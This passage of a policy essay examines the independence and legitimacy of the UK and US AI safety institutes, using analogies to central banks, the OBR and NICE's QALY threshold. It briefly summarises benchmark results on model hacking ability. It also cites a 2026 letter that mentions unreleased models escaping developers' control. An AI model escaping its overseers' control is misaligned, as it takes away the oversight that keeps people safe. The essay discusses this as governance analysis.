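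Developers can also influence the institutes through ministers. On the day Kyle changed UK AISI's remit, he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the American administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. Such influence is harder to prove than the removal of a director, and no public record shows that a developer has made either institute change a finding. Pressure could have subtler effects, such as deterring staff from proposing a test that the company would refuse.

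### Security agencies

The June order classifies the tests behind the NSA's threshold for "covered frontier models", so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether the agency applies it equally to every company.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office. She expects that companies will learn how their own models scored, but that many of the people who defend important computer networks will not see those results. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and keeps records that courts and independent experts can eventually review. The order allows officials to share assessments with researchers "as appropriate", but leaves officials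 to decide when that is.

The NSA also has mixed interests. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a model that is very good at hacking may be both a danger and a useful tool. The agency might assess such a model fairly, but an outside check is more valuable when the assessor could benefit from the capability. The order may also have taken work away from the civilian testers. Gizmodo reports that some officials believed the order had assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

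CAISI's own publications weaken the case for keeping results secret. Its July report on Kimi K3 details the model's hacking ability. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20 of the 41 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The report includes error bars and warns that the simulated network had no active defenders.

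Anyone with the necessary skill and computing power can repeat the ExploitBench part, and the private tasks stay private. If CAISI can safely publish this about a model that criminals would soon be able to download, a similar report on a closed American model, which its developer can monitor and withdraw, would probably be no more dangerous. It would make sense to withhold a few findings, such as an unfixed way around the model's safeguards.

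UK AISI also has close ties to the security agencies. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In September 2025 GCHQ's former chief AI officer became the institute's interim director, according to Transformer. These links bring in expertise that a civilian office would struggle to find. They also reduce what the public can learn, because British freedom of information law exempts anything that GCHQ supplies. If the institute based its risk estimates on GCHQ's figures for the number of likely attackers, it might be unable to show how it had reached those estimates.

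### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

Central banks have faced a similar problem. A government that controls interest rates may be tempted to cut them before an election, even though the cut will cause inflation later. But if a central bank decides everything, unelected officials choose how much inflation the country should have.

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished goal independence, the freedom to choose one's aims, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to pursue them. They argued that central banks should have instrument independence but not goal independence, and should answer for their results. A vague goal blurs the distinction. The law required the German Bundesbank to protect the currency but set no figure for inflation, so the bank had considerable freedom to decide what protecting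 the currency meant.

The Bank of England has worked on this principle since 1997. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, sets the inflation target, currently 2% a year, and a committee of nine at the Bank sets the interest rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. The government can override the Bank in extreme economic circumstances, but never has.

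Under the same arrangement for AI, politicians would set the risk limit and the institute would be free to measure and report against it. Parliament might limit the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people to 1 in 10,000 per model per year. The institute would choose the tests, build the risk models and publish its estimates without needing a minister's approval. If it could not show with 95% confidence that a model's risk was below the limit, its director would write an open letter, and the minister would have to respond.

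Politicians could still change the limit, but only openly and for every model. That would make it harder to relax the limit when a popular model from a domestic company exceeded it. It would also have been better than the process used to withdraw Fable, in which the same officials decided both how much danger was acceptable and whether the model exceeded that level.

Debelle and Fischer's point about vague goals applies here as well. If Parliament prohibited only "material" risks, the institute would have to decide what "material" meant, which would give it goal independence, intended or not. Even the figure of 1 in 10,000 would leave it some of that independence unless Parliament also specified the unit, the baseline and the required confidence.

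### Where the analogy fails

Britain divides the work on inflation between three bodies. An AI institute that only measured and reported would resemble the statistics office more than the central bank.

| Task | Inflation | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Chancellor | Parliament or a minister |
| Measure | Office for National Statistics | The institute |
| Act | Bank of England, through interest rates | A regulator, or the developer voluntarily |
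| See whether it worked | Monthly inflation figures | Possibly never |

The Bank of England can raise interest rates even if the Chancellor objects, but UK AISI cannot require a developer to add a safeguard. Instrument independence would therefore be worth much less to the institute, and the arrangement would need a regulator that could act on its findings.

The last row is a more serious problem, because an AI institute's errors would be harder to detect than the Bank's. When British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, everyone could see that the Bank had missed its target. Suppose an AI institute reports that 20 models are each at the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, but their true risk is ten times higher. If the risks are independent, the chance of a decade without a disaster is 82%, compared with 98% if the institute were right. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence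 for either estimate. It would take about 166 such years to favour the institute's estimate by odds of 20 to 1.

An AI institute could be far too cautious for decades without anyone being able to prove it. The public accepts an independent central bank partly because people can judge its results, but an AI institute would have to earn the public's trust through its methods. It would also have to make some value judgements while measuring, such as whether to count a nearly correct laboratory protocol as a success, so choosing the means could never be fully separated from setting the goal.

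A closer British comparison might be the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which the government created in 2010. The Chancellor sets rules for government borrowing and debt, and the OBR judges whether the government has a better than even chance of meeting them. It has no power over taxes or spending. Like an AI institute, it has to estimate the probability of a future event.

Every year, the OBR compares its old forecasts with what happened. An AI institute could do the same with smaller predictions, such as when a downloadable model will match today's best closed model, or how long a new safeguard will withstand attacks after release. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 roughly matched the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released about four months earlier, is the kind of result that could test the first prediction. Repeated errors would be a reason to doubt the institute's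 estimates of catastrophe, though accurate predictions would not prove those estimates right.

### Protections

A fixed term would address what happened to Burns, who had no legal right to stay, but it would not have prevented Fall's resignation. The OBR's chair serves a five-year term, and the Chancellor needs the agreement of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss one. A similar rule for UK AISI would be simple to write. In the United States, a fixed term alone might achieve little. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics has a four-year term, but Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court also limited Congress's power to protect the heads of agencies from dismissal. Congress could at least require written reasons for a dismissal.

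The June halt shows the need for a duty to publish that does not depend on a minister's permission. The OBR had a comparable problem in September 2022, when the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without the forecast it had offered to produce, and the government's borrowing costs rose sharply. Parliament passed a law in 2024 that lets the OBR assess major tax and spending plans even if the Chancellor has not asked it to. An AI institute could have a similar right, with a deadline for each report and the same format for foreign and domestic models. Someone other than the minister would need to approve any deletions, or officials could remove the conclusions and call them secret.

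The case for separate funding is weaker, because there is no public evidence that anyone has threatened an institute's budget to change a finding. The danger is still plausible, since Congress set a maximum for CAISI's funding in 2026 but no minimum, and the Institute for Progress notes that officials have considerable discretion over most of the money for NIST's laboratories. The Institute for Progress suggests letting other agencies buy evaluations from CAISI, which could make the centre dependent on the security agencies as customers. It also supports a NIST foundation through which companies and philanthropies could help pay for fellowships and partnerships.

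A compulsory levy on developers would be a safer way to pay for tests of their models than gifts, because a company could not withhold it after a bad result. The Bank of England funds its monetary policy work through a levy on banks and building societies. Legislators could set the AI levy for several years at a time, so that neither ministers nor developers could cut it quickly.

Legal rights of access would end the institutes' dependence on developers' goodwill. The OBR has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, and the EU's AI Office can already demand access to models. A similar right for the British and American institutes should cover versions without safeguards, since a test of the public version may show only how well the model refuses. It should also override any contract that would keep the institutes' conclusions secret. Companies might volunteer less information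 beyond what the law required, so the institutes would still need good relations with them.

None of these protections would cover classified work by the NSA, which is outside the institutes. Reviewers with security clearance could check whether the agency applied its threshold consistently and whether its tests supported its decisions. Congress's intelligence committees or the Government Accountability Office could do this in the United States, and the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament could in Britain. They could then publish their conclusions without revealing the tests.

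## Legitimacy: whose number it should be

An institute could be independent of ministers, developers and security agencies and still have no right to decide how much danger other people must live with. Suppose UK AISI measured every model perfectly and announced that it would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Someone who might be among the 1,000 could trust the measurements and still ask who gave the institute the authority to choose that limit. Better tests would not answer that question, because it is about what entitles a body to set a limit for people who may disagree with it and cannot avoid the risk.

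### Five possible grounds

| Ground | What it requires | Do UK AISI and CAISI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters can remove whoever decides | No, though they answer to elected governments |
| Delegation by law | A legislature has given the body the decision | No |
| Expertise | The body understands the subject better than others do | Yes for testing models, no for valuing lives |
| Fair procedure | The body hears those affected, gives reasons and accepts challenges | Partly, for guidance on testing |
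| Consent | The people exposed have agreed to the risk | No |

Ministers and legislators have the most familiar claim to set the threshold because they are elected. But voters choose a government on taxes, hospitals and other issues, and few will have thought about a limit on AI risk. Elections mainly let voters punish a bad decision afterwards, which is less useful for rare catastrophes because a minister who accepts too much risk will probably leave office before one happens.

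Legislatures delegate many safety limits, as Congress did when it left the ozone limit to the Environmental Protection Agency. Among the AI bodies, the EU's AI Office comes closest to having this kind of delegated authority, since the AI Act lets it act against systemic risks it considers too high. British ministers, by contrast, said in 2023 that their institute would not be responsible for release decisions.

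The institutes' best claim to set risk thresholds is their expertise, but knowing more about a danger does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it on others. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". As Koessler and colleagues explain, whoever sets a risk threshold has to decide how much to value a human life, how much to value future generations, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Technical expertise, such as a chemist's knowledge of nerve agents, gives no special insight into these questions.

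Consent cannot work for a frontier model as it does in a drug trial, where each volunteer can read about the dangers and refuse. A single refusal among eight billion people would block every release, and the same rule would have blocked cars and power stations. A fair procedure is a more realistic aim. An institute could go some way towards one without new powers by publishing options for the threshold, inviting objections and answering them. CAISI already takes public comments on its drafts about measurement.

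### The case for the institutes

Supporters can concede most of this and still argue that leaving the decision to developers is worse. Developers already decide how much risk to accept each time they release a model, usually without stating a limit. An institute has no financial stake in the release. It can also combine what companies and governments know. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on how many attackers there are and what they want.

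*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) made a version of this argument when developers were nearing their own thresholds. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. The company had set the threshold, judged how close the model was and chosen the response, an arrangement the Berkeley researchers called "chilling". They noted that makers of food and medicines are not allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety. They considered the institutes' early work promising but wanted independent oversight to go beyond testing and help determine the thresholds, with academics and civil society involved alongside governments.

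Institutes are also faster than parliaments. Neither Britain's promised bill nor any of the American proposals for certification has become law.

These arguments show that an institute has a better claim to set the number than a developer, but not a better claim than a minister, who can adopt an institute's draft quickly and whom voters can remove. Parliament's slowness also matters less for a tolerance level, which could stay the same for years, than for capability thresholds.

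### The case against them

No voter or legislature has authorised UK AISI or CAISI to decide how much risk to tolerate. This matters because the decision could mean accepting hundreds of deaths or keeping a valuable medical tool off the market.

The risk also crosses borders. If an event killed 1,000 people spread evenly across the world's population, eight or nine of them would be British and about 41 American. Most of the people exposed to the risk that a British limit allows would therefore have no vote in Britain. A country with a strict limit cannot fully protect itself, because attackers could use a model released under a looser limit elsewhere.

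Critics can also object that stating a threshold in technical terms hides a political choice. Participants in the 2025 workshop on thresholds saw this danger in numerical probabilities. A limit on total deaths also leaves out how the risk is distributed. According to Koessler and colleagues, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. Someone had to decide that those people deserved more protection, which a count of expected deaths would not have shown.

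Defenders of the institutes can fairly reply that the objection about borders applies just as much to parliaments and companies, since foreigners have no vote in Congress and no seat on a developer's board. The objection is a better argument for international agreement than for any particular national decision-maker. On technical form, defenders can say that a published number is easier to criticise than a phrase like "meaningful uplift" or the unwritten judgement behind the withdrawal of Fable. This is true if the institute also publishes its reasons for the number and the alternatives it rejected. Otherwise critics would know the limit but have little to argue with. Testers would need to be equally open about their own value judgements, such as how to score a borderline result.

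The reply to the first objection is weaker. An institute can point out that it answers to an elected minister, but that only helps if the minister makes the decision or a law delegates it to the institute.

### Democratic deliberation and binding standards

Two researchers at the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the power of the technology industry, make a more sweeping criticism. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that nobody can judge whether a system is safe until society has decided how much risk it will tolerate. They take this from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk, and he regarded technical experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society.

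Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. One treats disabling a single person for a year as worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, though the total is the same. The other counts only the total. He thought autocratic and military bodies relied too heavily on totals, while democratic governments used a mixture. Most proposed limits on AI catastrophes count total deaths, so on this view they leave out part of what democracies care about.

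Khlaaf and Myers West think that the public deliberation Starr had in mind has not happened for AI. They argue that companies and "AI safety" organisations have instead put forward their own tolerances, justifying them by an arms race with China and by "existential" risks that the two researchers consider speculative. Khlaaf and Myers West believe this weakens protection, particularly in military systems. Developers use established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely, which makes a system appear to meet standards that it would fail. Some people also want to accept an AI system if it performs as well as an average human. Khlaaf and Myers West reject this test for safety-critical uses, partly because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

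The complaint about weakened thresholds is most convincing where AI becomes part of something that already has a safety standard, such as a weapon or a power station. Adding a language model is no reason to relax that standard. The complaint applies less well to the misuse of a general-purpose model to make a pathogen, because that risk had no earlier limit to weaken.

The history is also less democratic than they suggest. They describe American safety thresholds as largely the product of broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. But the appointed members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals, after workshops and public comment, and in Britain the nuclear regulator drafted the tolerability figures. Starr, too, went beyond quantifying risk and recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, equal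 to the risks of routine living. He was arguably consistent, since he only recommended the limit and left the decision to others. Still, these cases suggest that an expert body can propose a number, and even adopt one, if a legislature has given it the job and the public can object.

A defender of the institutes might also argue that deliberation is too slow for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that this excuse has let developers take over the decision. They could add that many of the institutes' experts used to work for those developers, so giving the decision to an institute might not make it much more independent of them.

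The letter to Senate leaders of 16 September 2026, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), makes a more practical argument. Twenty organisations and five individuals asked for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They argued that companies had repeatedly released products that endangered users and had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. They also argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

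The signatories include Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety groups. They consider the risks from advanced AI "plausibly existential", so they disagree with Khlaaf and Myers West about the danger but agree that companies should not decide how much of it to accept. The shared conclusion is more persuasive because it does not depend on a particular view of how dangerous AI is.

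The letter refers to "the government" without specifying which part of it should set the limit. Congress could write one into law, the commerce secretary could issue one, or CAISI could set one under delegated authority. These options differ a great deal in legitimacy. The signatories also want states to remain free to go further than Congress. A federal limit would then be a minimum, and Californians could choose a stricter one, although it would not protect them from models used in other states.

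Developers could reply that the government's record is not reassuring either, because officials withdrew Fable without publishing a standard or their evidence. The signatories partly anticipate this by asking for transparent and independent evaluations. But a binding standard set in secret would meet the signatories' main demand and do little to answer the developers' complaint.

### What experts preferred in 2024

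*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked experts who should set thresholds. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford, invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Academics, officials, company staff and people from civil society each made up between a fifth and just over a quarter of the sample.

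The respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and 126 to 128 people answered the ones about who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
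| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

Respondents clearly rejected leaving the decision to companies. They objected much more mildly to governments acting alone, and were neutral about a joint arrangement in which, for example, governments set the outer limits and companies set individual thresholds within them. They favoured panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people.

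The survey did not offer AI safety institutes as an option for who should set the limit. It mentioned them only as examples of an independent public body that companies should notify when a model crosses a threshold. Respondents supported notification after a capability threshold is crossed (average score 1.16), but support was much weaker in the private sector than among the others (0.50 against 1.33). The results therefore support having institutes receive this information, but do not directly show whether they should choose the limit.

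"Governments alone" is also ambiguous, because someone who disagreed with that statement might still want an elected government to have the final say after hearing from a panel. The questions covered thresholds of every type, but a respondent could reasonably want a broad panel for a risk threshold, which expresses how much danger society will accept, and a small technical committee for a compute threshold.

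Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than authoritative. The sample was small, respondents may have understood key terms differently, and the questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea. Almost a third of the sample lived in the United States, and another 30% in Britain or France. People in an expert network may also favour panels because they would expect to sit on them.

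That last possibility might help explain whose advice they valued. Support for input from academic and research institutions averaged 1.43, compared with only 0.66 for input from the public. Some participants doubted that the public had enough technical knowledge to contribute. That concern is fair when deciding how to test a model, but weak when deciding how many deaths to risk for a given benefit, because technical knowledge gives experts little advantage in that decision.

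The researchers also ran an open online consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024, which drew 45 participants. Twelve emphasised expert assessment as a way to identify thresholds, and eight emphasised public consultation. However, people who answer an OECD consultation on AI thresholds are not typical of the public.

### Asking the public

The risks people already take can indicate what the public will tolerate. Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those that others impose on them. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year. If driving counts as a chosen risk and AI as an imposed one, his ratio would allow 1.6 deaths a year from AI in Britain, or one event that killed 1,000 people there about every 600 years. This is slightly stricter than allowing each of 20 models a 1 in 10,000 yearly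 risk of causing such an event, which would permit one about every 500 years.

This calculation rests on doubtful assumptions. Many people have no practical alternative to driving, and people can tolerate a risk without approving of it. In a 1978 survey by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, a group of Oregon residents thought the current risks of many familiar technologies were too high. On average, Schuett and colleagues' respondents were neutral about basing AI limits on everyday behaviour (a mean rating of −0.02).

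Another way is to ask the public what level of risk is acceptable. A poll could do this cheaply, but few people have a settled view on whether a threshold of 1 in 10,000 is better than 1 in 100,000, and their answers may depend on the wording. A panel that meets for several days gives its members time to learn what the figures mean. Ziosi and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Choi and Rogers to give the public a say in the criteria for accepting AI risks, and name stakeholder panels as one way to do this.

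A stakeholder panel brings together organised interests, whereas a citizens' panel consists of ordinary people chosen by lottery. Stakeholders know more, but someone has to decide who counts as one. Ziosi and colleagues describe a technical standard on the effects of AI that lists pedestrians, taxi unions, urban planners, parking enforcers and disability advocates among those affected by self-driving cars. The list for a general-purpose model would be much longer. Companies would also have seats, although the surveyed experts considered conflicts of interest one of the main problems in setting thresholds. A lottery avoids much of this, because most of the people it selects will have no financial stake in the outcome.

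UK AISI could support a citizens' panel without choosing the limit itself. It could present the options, explain how uncertain the estimates are, and have outside critics and developers do the same. The panel would recommend a tolerance level, and the minister would accept it or publish reasons for choosing another. This would take months, which is acceptable for setting a tolerance level but too slow for deciding about a model due for release next week. Organisers could also include people from other countries, as the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change did with 100 members chosen by lottery. Some foreigners could then give their views, though foreigners would still have no vote.

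Panels also have weaknesses. The organisers choose the witnesses and the question, and voters cannot remove a member who makes a foolish recommendation. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for systematically involving affected people remain limited or underused. A company or minister could hold a panel, ignore it and still advertise the consultation. A duty to respond publicly to the panel's recommendations would make that harder.

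### The price of a year of healthy life

Britain has had a similar dispute over a number that combines evidence and values. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is equivalent to one year in perfect health. For most medicines, NICE long used a limit of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

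Suppose a new drug costs £50,000 more than the current treatment and gives patients two extra years at 80% of full health. That is 1.6 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) at £31,250 each, so the drug would normally have failed under a £30,000 limit. A higher limit would let it through, but the NHS would have to take the money from other patients' care. Economists at the University of York estimated in 2015 that existing NHS spending produced a QALY for about £13,000. On that figure, other patients lose about 2.3 QALYs for each one the NHS buys at £30,000.

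NICE had not formally raised its cost-effectiveness threshold since its foundation in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. The threshold range had little scientific basis, as a parliamentary committee complained in 2008, and it had never been an election issue. NICE's legitimacy in using it rested on a legal mandate to assess treatments and on a procedure in which independent committees heard from patients and clinicians, published their reasons and allowed appeals.

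From 2002 NICE also had a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public, which advised on values but did not set the limit. In 2006 most council members supported some form of "rule of rescue", under which the NHS would spend more to save an identifiable person in immediate danger. Their advice made the value judgement visible, but the decision stayed with NICE officials, who declined to adopt a separate rule because other patients would lose treatment as a result.

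On 1 December 2025 the government announced that the range would rise to £25,000–£35,000 as part of a medicines deal with the United States. Bangor University (2026) describes pressure to open the British market to American drug companies and an agreement to raise NHS spending on new medicines by 25%. NICE (2025) already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, and expected the new range to add three to five approvals a year. Its chief executive, Samantha Roberts, said it was right for the government to decide the level of health spending in a tax-funded service.

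Ministers did not yet have the legal power to impose the figure. On 9 December, eight days after announcing the new range, they began a five-week consultation on giving themselves that power. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses, and 40% of the written comments on the main question raised concerns about political interference. The department went ahead, arguing that the limit was "a matter of public policy" because it determined how much of the health budget went to new treatments.

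Since 24 March 2026, the health secretary has been able to direct NICE on the limit it uses when evaluating medicines. NICE still controls its other methods and judges each medicine. Some respondents, including businesses, wanted ministers to be able to direct those methods too, such as how NICE discounts future costs and benefits, but the department refused. An AI minister with power over the risk limit could expect developers to ask for ministerial control over the tests too.

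NICE no longer has to consult on changes that follow from a direction, a change that 76% of respondents opposed. The department reasoned that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to the elected government. That explains why NICE should not reopen the decision, but it doesn't justify ministers failing to consult on the figure themselves.

Parliament had little control over the change. Ministers used a procedure under which regulations become law unless either House votes to annul them. A Lords committee complained on 17 March that the government had not explained its policy clearly enough, according to the UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026). On 15 April, three weeks after the regulations took effect, a joint committee of both Houses reported an "unusual or unexpected use" of the power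 under which they were made. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* records that the committee made that criticism only four times in a session in which it examined 1,324 instruments. Motions to stop the regulations lapsed when the session ended.

The government also refused to publish its impact assessment of the new range. In a written answer, a health minister called the information commercially sensitive (Parallel Parliament, *Drugs*, 2026). By September, the chairs of six parliamentary committees had asked the National Audit Office to examine whether the deal offered value for money (Bone, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*, 2026). Drug companies see the deal more favourably. Their trade body estimates that about 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, *15,000 patients per year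 could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, 2026), but this estimate does not include how many other patients will lose care.

The government had a good claim to make the decision, since an elected minister should be able to choose how much tax money goes to new medicines. But its procedure was poor. It promised the figure to another country before consulting on the power to set it, and it withheld the evidence about who would lose. NICE had previously followed a better procedure but had a weaker claim to choose the number. An AI institute that set its own tolerance level would be in NICE's former position, but without NICE's legal mandate or 25 years of experience.

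A British limit on AI risk could face the same kind of pressure. Most frontier models are American, and CAISI's duties include resisting foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. If a limit of 1 in 10,000 kept an American model out of Britain, American negotiators could offer lower tariffs in return for loosening it to 1 in 1,000. A minister might have good economic reasons to agree, but the extra risk would fall on people who had no part in the negotiation, many of them in other countries.

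Parliament could make such a change harder to hide by passing a law that required the minister to publish UK AISI's estimate of the added risk before changing the limit. The law could also require both Houses to approve the new limit before it took effect. Ministers could still raise the limit for a trade deal, but they would have to tell Parliament how many more deaths they expected.
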